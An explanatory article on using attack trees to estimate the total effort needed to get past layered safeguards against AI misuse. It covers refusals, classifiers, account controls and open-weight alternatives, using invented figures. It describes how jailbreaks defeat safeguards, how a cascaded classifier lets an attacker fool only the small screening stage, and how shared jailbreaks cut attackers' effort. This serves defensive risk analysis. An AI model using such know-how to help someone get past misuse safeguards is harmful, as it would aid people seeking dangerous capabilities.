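# Attack trees and the cheapest route through layered safeguards against AI misuse

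## What is an attack tree, and what barriers does someone misusing AI face?

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller tasks, so that an analyst can map the known ways of reaching the goal and compare the resources each would require. The method suits any case in which an attacker can choose between routes, including the misuse of AI models. Developers put several barriers in front of a would-be wrongdoer and want to know how hard those barriers are to beat in combination.

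Developers tend to know more about how hard each safeguard is to beat than about how hard the whole set is to beat. A company that offers an AI model online can pay people to look for ways past the model's refusals and record how many hours they need, and pay others to find out how long a banned user takes to get back in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls the existing tests "a patchwork of evidence" that is often difficult to connect to real decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about them. Even with good figures for every barrier, a developer would not know the total effort an attack requires. If one barrier takes 40 hours to beat and another takes 20, an attacker may have to beat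 both, or only the easier one, or may be able to avoid the service altogether. An attack tree records which of these is the case.

### Goals, steps and routes

The best-known introduction to the method is *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article by the security specialist Bruce Schneier that uses a physical safe as its example. The goal, at the top of the tree, is to open the safe. An attacker can do this in four ways: pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange a faulty installation that makes the safe easy to open later. Any one of the four is enough, so they form an OR. Learning the combination splits further, since the attacker can find it written down or get it from someone who knows it. One way to get it from someone is to eavesdrop. The attacker then has to overhear a conversation and somebody has to state the combination in it, and because both are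 required, these two tasks form an AND.

A step is a task at the bottom of the tree, which the analyst does not split further and which has its own cost. A route is a set of steps that together reach the goal, where every step is needed. Cutting the safe open is a route of one step, and eavesdropping is a route of two. Cutting the safe open and also bribing someone for the combination is not a route, because either step could be left out. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, call the steps basic actions and the combinations that reach the goal attack vectors.

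Schneier first marks every step as possible or impossible. An OR is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND is possible only if all of them are. In his sample tree, two attacks are possible: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He then replaces the marks with costs, which are calculated from the bottom of the tree up. An OR costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND costs the sum of its branches.

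In a patent on the same method, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, Schneier (1998) gives a purely illustrative cost for every step of the safe tree. The step costs below are his, and the costs on the OR and AND lines follow from the two rules.

- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
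    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe that person: $60,000
      - Blackmail that person: $100,000
      - Threaten that person: $20,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to the conversation: $20,000
        - Get someone to state the combination: $40,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000
  - Get the installer to install it improperly: $100,000

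Eavesdropping costs $60,000 because the attacker has to pay for both of its parts. Getting the combination from a person costs $20,000, the price of a threat, which is the cheapest of the four methods. Opening the safe costs $10,000, because an attacker can cut it open.

Not every attacker can take every route. Cutting open the safe, for example, needs special equipment. In the 1999 article, Schneier finds that the cheapest attack without such equipment is bribery, at $20,000. (The prices of bribes and threats are reversed in the patent.) Suppose the employer raises the salary of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000. The attacker would then turn to threats, which cost $60,000. Raising the price of a bribe by $60,000 therefore adds only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe.

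Schneier's second example is PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. People concerned about its security usually focused on whether the key should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, since a longer key makes the encryption harder to break. But when Schneier drew a tree with the goal of reading a PGP-encrypted message, breaking the encryption was far from the cheapest route. An attacker could record the passphrase as the user typed it, or capture the message on the screen after the recipient had decrypted it. Those routes cost the same whatever the length of the key, so a longer key doesn't make the cheapest attack more expensive. He compares it to an enormous stake in the ground, which helps only if the enemy runs right into it, whereas a lower palisade could go all the way around.

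A tree can only contain attacks that somebody has thought of. Schneier advises passing the draft to another person, letting them add what they can, and repeating this over months if necessary. In the patent, he also adds branches labelled "unknown attack" beneath the OR nodes. An analyst who has spent little time on the system should give those branches a low cost, while one who has searched for a long time and found nothing more may give them a high cost.

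### Where the method comes from

Attack trees grew out of safety engineering. Bell Labs introduced fault trees in 1961 to study ballistic missiles, according to *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021). A fault tree has the failure of a system at the top and the failures of components at the bottom, connected by ANDs and ORs. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the security version to Weiss, who published "threat logic trees" in 1991. One of his trees had the goal of obtaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. He also gave the first simple procedure for calculating values from the bottom of a tree to the top.

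Kordy and colleagues trace the name "attack trees" to Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998), *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, a paper that Schneier co-wrote, although many later writers credit him alone. By 2013 they had counted more than 30 related methods. Some of these add the defender's measures and the attacker's responses, producing an attack-defence tree. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies attack-defence trees to systems built on large language models.

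### Why analysts count effort

Budde and colleagues show that fault trees and attack trees, in their basic form, are the same mathematical object. The difference is in how their probabilities are calculated. A safety engineer wants the probability that the system fails, and every path to failure adds to it. If either of two independent faults would stop a machine, and one has a 50% chance of occurring and the other 30%, the chance that the machine stops is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15, or 65%. Subtracting 0.15 avoids counting cases with both faults twice. An attacker who has two options with those same chances of success, but time for only one, takes the 50% option, and the other adds nothing. For one small tree, Budde and colleagues get 0.455 when they read it as a fault tree and 0.35 when they read it as an attack tree.

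In his patent, Schneier describes safety as "the security of a system with entropy as the attacker". Random failures affect strong and weak parts alike, but a human attacker looks for the weak one, so the OR rule uses only the cheapest branch.

Probabilities are also much harder to obtain in security than in safety. An engineer can observe how long a type of pump runs before it breaks, but Budde and colleagues note that the probabilities of attacks are very hard to know and that undiscovered vulnerabilities may raise them.

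Effort is easier to measure, because a tester can try the task and record the hours. It also distinguishes cases that look equally unsafe by success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes two language models that attackers break every time within the test's budget, although one takes ten times as much effort as the other.

Probability still matters, since an attacker can often improve the chance of success by spending more. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) deals with mixed trees, in which the attacker chooses some events and others happen by accident, and computes the best trade-offs between cost and probability. For a first estimate, though, hours are useful because an analyst can compare them with the time attackers are prepared to spend. A project of 260 hours deters someone who would give up after 100 hours, but not someone who would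 carry on for a year.

That comparison requires a description of the attacker. Salter and colleagues describe adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance of risk, and consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit those adversaries. Clymer and colleagues focus on novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as an attempt at misuse only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks, and they have experts estimate how much time such people would be willing to put in.

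### Three kinds of barrier

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a harmful project faces three kinds of barriers: model safeguards, account controls and offline barriers. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with measures they expect leading AI companies to use. Most of these measures are model safeguards or account controls.

Model safeguards act on individual requests. The developer trains the model to refuse requests that might help with large-scale harm, and adds classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. In Clymer and colleagues' design, an input classifier rejects harmful requests before the model sees them, and an output classifier reads the request and answer together and blocks harmful answers. Both log what they block. *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists what AI providers document about their controls, reports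 that safety classifiers on Anthropic's own servers can stop an answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help despite these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests.

Account controls act on the user over time. Identity checks, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, make it difficult to open a new account after losing an old one. Monitoring across conversations can detect a pattern that no single request would reveal. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper temporarily suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans anyone who continues. If the logged incidents are serious enough, staff review them and report the user to the authorities. Not all real services work this way. OpenAI's published safety guidance recommends KYC checks, but according to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI leaves them entirely to the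 customers who build on its models.

The hypothetical developer takes two further measures to keep these barriers from weakening over time. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. It also updates the model and the classifiers every 24 hours using the jailbreaks it has found, so an attacker who has spent a week finding one cannot count on it still working a week later.

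Offline barriers are obstacles outside the AI service. A harmful project requires skills, materials, money and time, and it exposes the person to legal risk. These obstacles would exist without AI, so Clymer and colleagues start their calculation with them. They have the developer estimate a novice's chance of success without the AI assistant, for any given amount of time invested, and then ask how much the assistant changes that chance. A model that can shorten the learning is worth misusing because it lowers one of the offline barriers.

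### An example with invented numbers

A small tree can include all three kinds of barrier. Every number in it is invented, and it doesn't describe any real project, model or service.

The attacker's goal is to complete a harmful project. This requires both 200 hours of offline work and enough expert knowledge to do the work properly, so the two form an AND. The knowledge can come from any of three sources, which form an OR.

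One source is a hosted AI model, a capable model that runs on its developer's servers. The attacker needs 40 hours to get past the model safeguards AND 20 hours to keep usable accounts, for a total of 60. Another source is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's service. The attacker has no account to lose, but the model is weaker and gives worse advice. This route takes 90 hours, including the extra offline work that the worse advice causes. The last source is 300 hours of learning without AI.

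| Source of knowledge | Effort to get the knowledge (hours) | Offline work on every route (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | 40 + 20 = 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Weaker open-weight model | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| No AI | 300 | 200 | 500 |

At the OR, the attacker chooses the fastest source, which takes 60 hours. The AND at the top adds the 200 hours of offline work, so the whole project takes 260 hours. Adding 40 and 20 for the two barriers assumes that work on one doesn't change how hard the other is, which can easily be false.

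## How is the cheapest route calculated?

The invented example has three routes, so an analyst can add up the cost of each one and compare the totals. This quickly becomes impractical for larger trees. If a project has 20 tasks and the attacker can do each of them in two ways, the tree has 40 steps and 2^20 routes, more than a million. With Schneier's two rules for ORs and ANDs, the analyst can find the cheapest route using 20 comparisons and 19 additions. But the rules can give the wrong answer when one step helps with several tasks.

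### Routes and their costs

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines a route by first defining when any set of steps succeeds. A set succeeds at an OR if it succeeds at one or more of the branches, and at an AND if it succeeds at all of them. It succeeds overall if it succeeds at the top of the tree. A route is a minimal successful set, meaning that removing any step would make it fail.

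In their example, a thief wants a PIN code. The thief can either steal the notebook containing it or both intercept transactions and break their encryption. Five sets of steps succeed: the two technical steps together, the notebook alone, and the notebook with either or both of the technical steps. Only the first two are routes, because a thief who has the notebook doesn't need the technical steps.

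The cost of a route R is the sum of the costs c(s) of its steps s. The cost of a tree T is the cost of its cheapest route:

cost(T) = min over all routes R of [ sum of c(s) for every step s in R ]

Leaving out the sets with unnecessary steps does not change the lowest cost, because an extra step never makes an attack cheaper.

### Working from the bottom up

The bottom-up algorithm calculates this minimum without listing the routes. It has three cases, and the analyst applies it to the node at the top of the tree:

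1. If the node is an OR, calculate the value of every branch and return the smallest.
2. If the node is an AND, calculate the value of every branch and return the sum.
3. If the node is a step, return the cost of that step.

For an OR or an AND, the algorithm runs again on each branch, so the calculation goes down to the steps and then comes back up. This calculation produced the total of 260 hours in the invented example. The algorithm visits every node once, so a tree twice as large takes about twice as long.

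It may seem risky to settle the choice at an OR before looking at the rest of the tree. The choice is safe because of a simple equation:

a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c)

On the left, the attacker picks the cheaper of b and c and then adds a. On the right, the attacker works out the cost of both complete routes and picks the cheaper one. The results are equal because a adds the same amount to both routes. In the example, the attacker needs the 200 hours of offline work whichever source of knowledge they use, so those hours can't change which source is cheapest.

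Mauw and Oostdijk (2006) prove in *Foundations of Attack Trees* that the bottom-up value of a whole tree equals the minimum over its full list of attacks. They use two rules to rewrite the tree as that list. One merges an AND inside another AND into a longer AND. The other splits an AND that contains an OR into several ANDs, one for each option. Their example, a tree for getting a free lunch, becomes a list of six attacks. Merging doesn't change the cost because it only regroups the numbers being added, and the equation above shows that splitting doesn't change it either.

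### Time, skill and probability

The proof also covers quantities other than cost. Mauw and Oostdijk allow any quantity that has one operation for ORs and another for ANDs, as long as the order and grouping of branches don't matter and the AND operation distributes over the OR operation, as addition distributes over taking the minimum. The table below gives the operations for five quantities that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list, with invented values for an AND of two steps.

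| Quantity | At an OR | At an AND | Two steps joined by AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | smallest | sum | $40 and $20 give $60 |
| Time, one step after the other | smallest | sum | 40 and 20 hours give 60 hours |
| Time, both steps at once | smallest | largest | 40 and 20 hours give 40 hours |
| Skill | smallest | largest | levels 4 and 2 give level 4 |
| Probability of success | largest | product | 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.2 |

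When an attack requires several steps, analysts add the costs of the steps but take the highest skill level among them. Money spent on one step is no longer available for the next, but attackers don't use up their skill, and someone who can do a level 4 step can also do a level 2 step. If analysts added skill levels too, ten easy steps would seem to require more expertise than one very difficult step.

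The maximum also applies to time when several people work in parallel, since the attack takes as long as its slowest step. Working in parallel shortens the calendar time, but the hours of work still add up. Some steps have to wait for others. In the invented example, the attacker needs the knowledge before starting the offline work, so the two can't be done in parallel, even with a helper. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle such cases with a sequential AND, which has its own operation.

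Multiplying probabilities assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. The maximum at the OR node is the chance of success for an attacker who commits to the most promising route.

Mauw and Oostdijk also give an example that breaks the condition, which is the cost of defending against every attack. A defender can stop one attack by blocking whichever of its steps is cheapest to block, and the cost of stopping all attacks is the sum of these amounts. The operations are therefore the sum at an OR and the minimum at an AND. Suppose an attacker needs step a and either b or c, and that blocking these steps costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. The bottom-up algorithm gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. Going through the attacks one at a time gives 3 for blocking b and 4 for blocking c, a total of 7. The bottom-up figure is the better answer here, since blocking a stops both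 attacks, but an analyst can't use one method as a shortcut for the other because they can give different results.

### When one step serves two purposes

Suppose an attacker has to complete two tasks. Step a or step b completes one, and step b or step c the other. The tree is AND(OR(a, b), OR(b, c)), and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a a cost of 3, b a cost of 2 and c a cost of 4.

The bottom-up algorithm picks b at both ORs, for 2 each time, and adds these to return 4. But the attacker only has to do b once, which costs 2. The tree has two routes, b alone for 2 and a with c for 7, and neither costs 4.

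The equation that justified the algorithm doesn't hold in this case, because it requires the rest of the attack to cost the same whichever option the attacker picks. But an attacker who has already paid for b in one task gets it for free in the other.

When calculating costs, the algorithm counts a shared step every time it appears. Duplicates can't lower the total, so the result is either correct or too high, and an overestimate makes the system look safer than it is. The algorithm can also pick the wrong route. If the attacker could reach the goal through a separate step that costs 3, the algorithm would choose that step over the route through b, which it counts as 4 although b costs only 2.

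An analyst first has to decide whether a repeated label stands for a single action. Wideł (2019), in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*, uses a tree in which phishing appears twice, once for getting a bank customer's user name and once for getting the password. If one fake website collects both, the attacker pays for it once, but if the attacker needs two separate tricks, both costs count and the bottom-up total is right. Wideł recommends using the same label only for the same action and giving separate actions slightly different names. When steps with the same label share a single node, branches can meet again further down, so the structure is no longer strictly a tree, though most authors still call it one.

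Skill levels don't have this problem. If steps a, b and c require levels 3, 2 and 4, the algorithm picks level 2 at both ORs and takes the larger of 2 and 2, which is still 2. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the bottom-up algorithm works with shared steps if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged and adding an unnecessary step never makes an attack better for the attacker. Skill and parallel time meet both conditions. Cost and sequential time fail the first, since 2 + 2 isn't 2, and so does probability, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

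### Why shared steps make the calculation hard

Budde and Stoelinga (2021) prove in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches can share steps. A method that was fast on every such tree would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers have sought for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

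The proof relies on satisfiability, a problem from logic. A formula consists of requirements such as "x is true or y is false", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every requirement is met. Any such formula can become an attack tree. Each variable becomes an OR between two steps, "make it true" and "make it false". Each requirement becomes an OR between the steps that would meet it, and an AND at the top joins all these ORs.

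If the formula has 50 variables, every successful attack needs at least 50 steps, because it must include one for each variable. An attack with exactly 50 steps makes every variable either true or false, never both, so it exists only if the formula has a solution. If every step costs 1, the cheapest route costs 50 when there is a solution and more than 50 when there isn't. A program that quickly found the cheapest route through any tree could therefore quickly solve any satisfiability problem.

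This result is about the worst case. When a tree has few shared steps, an analyst can run the bottom-up algorithm once for every combination of doing and not doing them. In the example, only b is shared. Doing b completes both tasks for 2, while skipping it means the attacker needs a and c, for 7. The smaller result, 2, is correct. Ten shared steps take at most 1,024 runs, which a computer can easily handle, but each further shared step doubles that number. Wideł's thesis develops a more refined version of this method.

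Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that analysts can also divide the tree. If the steps in one part appear nowhere else, analysts can solve that part separately and replace it with a single step of the same cost. They then need the computationally intensive methods only for the parts where branches share steps.

### Decision diagrams

A more general solution is to turn the tree into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that each ask whether the attacker takes a particular step. The questions always come in the same order, and every path through the chart ends in success or failure. When two parts of the chart would be identical, the program keeps only one.

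For the tree with costs 3, 2 and 4, the chart can begin with whether the attacker does b. If so, the attack succeeds and there are no more questions. If not, the next question is whether the attacker does a. Without a, the attack fails. With a, the last question is whether the attacker also does c, and the attack succeeds only if the answer is yes.

The calculation starts at the end of the chart. Success has a value of 0 because no costs remain, and failure has a value of infinity. The value of each question is either the value after "no" or the cost of the step plus the value after "yes", whichever is smaller.

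- At c, the value is min(∞, 0 + 4) = 4.
- At a, the value is min(∞, 4 + 3) = 7.
- At b, the value is min(7, 0 + 2) = 2.

Each path through the chart contains at most one question about any given step, so the cost of that step is never counted twice. The calculation processes each question once, and its running time is proportional to the size of the chart.

In the worst case, though, the chart's size grows exponentially with the number of steps. The order of the questions can greatly affect the size, but finding the best order is also NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb to choose one.

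In practice, the charts are often small. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* describes a 50-node tree for an oil pipeline, which became a 66-node chart that took 80 milliseconds to analyse. The alternative is to check every set of steps, and a tree with 30 steps has about a billion sets. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) includes such a method for trees that contain defences, mainly as a reference point for faster algorithms.

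### Listing several of the cheapest routes

The minimum alone doesn't show how close the alternatives are. In the tree with costs 3, 2 and 4, the cheapest route costs 2 and the other costs 7. If the defender raises the cost of b to 50, the attacker switches to a and c, and the attack's cost rises only to 7. In the invented example, the totals are 260, 290 and 500 hours. However difficult the developer makes it to misuse the hosted model, the lowest total can't rise by more than 30 hours unless the open-weight route also becomes harder.

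The list is also useful when the estimates are rough. If the two cheapest routes are 30 hours apart and the testers' figures could easily be wrong by 50, the analyst can't be confident which is cheaper. An error of that size wouldn't reverse the order of the cheapest route and learning without AI, which are 240 hours apart.

Decision diagrams make it easy to list the cheapest routes. Every path that ends in success represents a successful set of steps, so a program can treat costs as distances and search for the shortest paths, much as navigation software does. Once the diagram is built, finding several routes takes little more time than finding one.

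The analyst has to check the list for sets with unnecessary steps. Suppose the attacker can reach the goal either with both a and b or with c alone. If the chart starts with a, one of its paths has the attacker do a, skip b and then do c. Doing a and c reaches the goal, but a is unnecessary, so this set isn't a route. Unless the analyst removes such sets, the list will overstate how many routes the attacker has.

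### Attackers who care about several things

One attacker may have plenty of time but little money, while another may pay a lot to avoid being noticed. Separate minimums for cost and time don't describe either attacker. The cheapest route may take 500 hours and the fastest may cost thousands of dollars, so there may be no attack that is both that cheap and that fast.

An analyst can instead calculate a Pareto front, which contains every route that no other route dominates. One route dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The table below extends the three-route example with invented figures for money and exposure, and with a fourth route that uses a slower open-weight model.

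| Source of knowledge | Money | Hours | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | $500 | 260 | 80% |
| Open-weight model | $2,000 | 290 | 95% |
| Slower open-weight model | $2,200 | 330 | 95% |
| No AI | $300 | 500 | 95% |

The slower open-weight model costs more money than the other one and is no less likely to attract notice, so it isn't on the front, but the other three options are. An attacker in a hurry would choose the hosted model, one with little money would learn without AI, and one who could afford $2,000 and feared discovery would use the faster open-weight model.

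To calculate a front from the bottom up, the program keeps a list of combinations at each node instead of a single number. At an OR, it merges the branches' lists and deletes the dominated entries. At an AND, it combines every entry from one branch with every entry from the other, adds the money and hours, multiplies the chances of escaping notice, and again deletes the dominated entries. If one branch has 10 entries and the other has 20, it has to consider 200 combinations, so the lists can become long. Shared steps cause the same problem as before. Fila and Wideł (2019), in *Efficient Attack-Defense Tree Analysis using Pareto Attribute Domains*, offer a general method for handling several quantities at once, and point out that the usual ways of handling repeated labels can take more computation than a single bottom-up pass.

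The distances between points on a front also matter. For the oil pipeline, *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* finds that the most expensive attack on the front costs only slightly more than the next one but is much more likely to succeed. An attacker would therefore usually choose it unless a strict budget ruled it out.

Damage needs different treatment, because an attack can do harm without reaching its final goal. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) describes an attacker who wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Breaking in costs 2 and does only $10,000 of damage, but also destroying the production robot brings the total cost to 5 and the damage to $310,000. Combining the cyberattack with the break-in costs 3 and does $210,000 of damage. This combination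 is on the Pareto front because no other attack does as much damage for a cost of 3 or less, even though the break-in doesn't help stop production.

A program that checked only routes would miss this combination. A program also can't discard an attack just because it does less damage at one point in the tree, since that attack may do more higher up. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore also record whether each attack has reached the current node. This cut computing time from several hours to less than 0.1 second for trees without shared steps. For trees with shared steps, they use integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no decisions.

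### When the costs are uncertain

So far, every step has had a known cost, but an analyst may know only that getting past the model safeguards takes between 20 and 80 hours. The easiest solution is to calculate the tree twice, once with the lowest value for every step and once with the highest. Raising the cost of a step never lowers the total for the cheapest route, so the true total must lie between the two results.

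Suppose, in the invented example, that getting past the hosted model's safeguards takes 20 to 80 hours and getting past its account controls takes another 10 to 40. The open-weight route takes 60 to 150 hours, and learning without AI takes 200 to 500. The hosted model is the quickest source of knowledge whether we compare the low estimates or the high ones, so acquiring the knowledge takes 30 to 120 hours. Adding 200 hours of offline work brings the cheapest route to 230 to 320 hours. The open-weight model could still be quicker for values within these ranges, for example if it took 70 hours and the hosted model took 100.

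The accuracy of an interval depends on the information behind it. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) build attack trees from MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of real cyberattacks, and let analysts give intervals instead of exact values. They estimate probabilities from how often attackers used each technique, but warn that these frequencies don't directly measure how likely an attack is, because the records only cover activity that has become public. A developer who estimated effort from the misuse it had caught would face a similar problem, since it would have no data on the people it had missed.

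Many analysts would replace each uncertain cost with its average and calculate as usual. At an AND this is correct, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. At an OR it can be badly wrong. Suppose an attacker has two routes, each of which costs either 50 or 150 hours with equal probability, independently of the other. Each route costs 100 hours on average, so the calculation with averages gives 100. But there are four equally likely cases:

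| First route | Second route | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 |

The cheaper route takes 75 hours on average, because the attacker has a 50-hour route in three cases out of four. With five such routes, the average would fall to about 53 hours, even though each route would still average 100. To avoid the mistake, an analyst can have a program draw a random cost for every step, calculate the cheapest route, repeat this thousands of times and average the results.

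The size of the effect depends on how the hours required by the two routes are related. If both routes always required few hours or both required many, for instance because they depended on the same undiscovered weakness, the cheaper route would average 100 hours and the attacker would gain nothing from having a choice.

The attacker also has to find out which route is quicker before doing most of the work. Someone who picks blindly spends 100 hours on average. Trying one route and switching if it proves difficult doesn't help in this example either. After 50 hours without success, the attacker knows that the route takes 150 hours and that 100 remain, which is the average for the other route. But learning in advance how long both routes take, by asking someone who had tried them or by running a quick test, would be worth up to 25 hours of the attacker's time. An attacker who can find this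 out gains from the defender's uncertainty, and a defender who uses averages will overestimate the effort required.

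## Why do the efforts needed to beat each barrier not add up?

In the invented example, beating the hosted model's safeguards took 40 hours and getting usable accounts took 20, for a total of 60. Even if those two figures stay the same, beating both barriers could take 45 hours or 120, depending on how the service works.

### Between the largest effort and the sum

Suppose an attacker has to beat several barriers and pays for each step only once, and suppose that taking one step never changes the cost of another. Let e1, e2 and so on stand for the cost of the cheapest set of steps that beats each barrier on its own. The total effort then lies between two limits:

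largest of e1, e2, … ≤ total effort ≤ e1 + e2 + …

The lower limit holds because any attack that beats every barrier also beats the hardest one, so it takes at least as much effort as the easiest way of beating that one. The upper limit holds because an attacker can carry out the easiest set of steps for each barrier in turn. Together these sets beat every barrier, and their total effort is the sum of the e's, or less if a step appears in more than one set. This argument also requires that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail, a property of ordinary attack trees that Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call coherence.

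Two barriers that take 40 and 20 hours to beat separately take between 40 and 60 hours to beat together. The range widens with more barriers, and ten barriers of 10 hours each could take anywhere from 10 to 100 hours. The total is lowest if a single step beats every barrier, as in the tree with costs 3, 2 and 4, and highest if no work on one barrier helps with another.

Any of these assumptions can fail for an AI service, and the total can then fall below the lower limit or rise above the upper one.

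### Avoiding a barrier

In the invented example, the attacker switches to the open-weight model once misusing the hosted one takes more than 30 extra hours. So if the developer improves the model safeguards so that getting past them takes 120 hours instead of 40, the attacker's total rises by only 30 hours. Getting past both online barriers would now take 140 hours, but the attacker can get the knowledge in 90 by using the open-weight model, which is less than the 120 hours for the model safeguards alone.

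In general, if a developer adds hours to a barrier on the quickest route, the total rises by the hours added or by the gap between that route and the quickest one around the barrier, whichever is smaller. Here the developer adds 80 hours and the gap is 30, so the total rises by 30 hours.

An attacker can sometimes avoid a barrier without leaving the service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two classifiers that the developer arranged to save compute. A small classifier screens every exchange between the user and the model, and passes only the exchanges it flags to a larger, more accurate classifier that uses about three times as much compute. An attacker who gets an exchange past the small classifier therefore doesn't have to beat the large one.

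In this arrangement, the service blocks an exchange only if both classifiers object, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them, which makes the two layers an OR in the attack tree. If fooling the small classifier takes 25 hours and fooling the large one takes 60 (both figures are invented), the attacker needs 25 hours, not 85. If both classifiers read every exchange and either could block it, the attacker would need at least 60 hours. The developer can reduce the problem by setting the small classifier to flag more exchanges, since the large one can clear any flagged by mistake. Red-teamers took 33 hours on average to find a serious weakness in this system, less than in an earlier system without the screening stage, though the classifiers also differed.

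### Shared and reused work

Testers usually examine one barrier at a time, so adding their estimates may count the same work twice. Suppose one team needs 40 hours to beat the model safeguards and another needs 20 to keep usable accounts, and each figure includes 15 hours spent learning how the service reacts to suspicious use. An attacker who faces both barriers has to learn this only once, so the total is 45 hours rather than 60.

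Separate tests can also miss the best method. Suppose a different method beats both barriers in 42 hours. The first team can beat the safeguards in 40 hours and the second can keep accounts in 20, so neither would report it as its fastest method. An attacker who had to beat both barriers would prefer it.

In the extreme case, every barrier has the same weakness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier work on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targets a property they all share can defeat the combination with no more effort than it takes to defeat one. Alotaibi and Ahmed see a reason to expect something similar in AI services, because a language model's safeguards may look very different but are all built around the same model. An input that moves the model away from its safe behaviour may also be one that the filters around it tend to misjudge.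 They treat this as a question for experiments, since safeguards can also fail together because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

Attackers can share work with each other too. Suppose one person spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak and passes it on, and each of 20 people, including the finder, spends 1 hour applying it. Together they spend 40 + 20 = 60 hours, or 3 hours each. For a group of n people, the average is

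40/n + 1 hours

A tester who worked alone and reported about 40 hours would be right about the first attacker but badly wrong about the others. Someone who receives the finished method for free spends only 1 hour on the safeguards, so in the invented example they could complete the project in 1 + 20 + 200 = 221 hours instead of 260.

The same reasoning applies to one attacker who has many questions. If each of 20 questions needed its own jailbreak and each jailbreak took 5 hours to find, finding them all would take 100 hours. A universal jailbreak that took 40 hours to find would work for all 20 questions.

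Sharing saves more work on some barriers than on others, because anyone can copy the text of a jailbreak but each person has to pass their own identity check. If each of the 20 people still has to spend 20 hours on accounts, the average for both online barriers is 23 hours. Repairs also limit how many people can reuse a jailbreak. If a daily update like the one in Clymer and colleagues' design arrives after only 5 people have used a jailbreak, those 5 have spent an average of 9 hours each on it, and everyone else needs a new one.

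### Starting again after a failure

So far, every step has succeeded at the first attempt. When Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga add probabilities to their model, the attacker's total effort includes failed steps as well as successful ones, but the attacker can attempt each step only once. Many real attackers would try again, and the extra effort would depend on how much of their earlier work the failure had destroyed.

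Engineers have studied the same problem in computers that crash. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) distinguishes jobs that can resume where they left off from jobs that must start over. Suppose an attack has several stages, and each attempt at stage i takes c_i hours and succeeds with probability p_i, however often the attacker has tried before. Stage i then takes 1/p_i attempts on average, so a stage that succeeds half the time takes two. If the attacker can resume after a failure, the expected effort is the sum of c_i/p_i over all stages.

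If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, each new attempt at a stage also requires passing all the earlier stages again. Let E_i be the expected effort to get past the first i stages, with E_0 = 0. An attempt at stage i costs E_(i−1) hours to get there and c_i hours for the stage itself, and the attacker needs 1/p_i such attempts on average:

E_i = (E_(i−1) + c_i) / p_i

For three stages, applying this rule three times gives

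E_3 = c_1/(p_1 p_2 p_3) + c_2/(p_2 p_3) + c_3/p_3

The general formula likewise divides the effort for each stage by the chance of getting through that stage and all the later ones, then adds the results. The table below shows the expected hours when each stage takes 10 hours and succeeds half the time.

| Number of stages | Attacker can resume | Attacker has to restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
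| 2 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 140 |
| 10 | 200 | 20,460 |

If testers measured each of three stages separately, they would report 20 hours for each, or 60 in total, but the attacker would need 140 hours on average to get through all three. The problem is the same as tossing a coin until it lands heads three times in a row, which takes 14 tosses on average, with each toss taking 10 hours.

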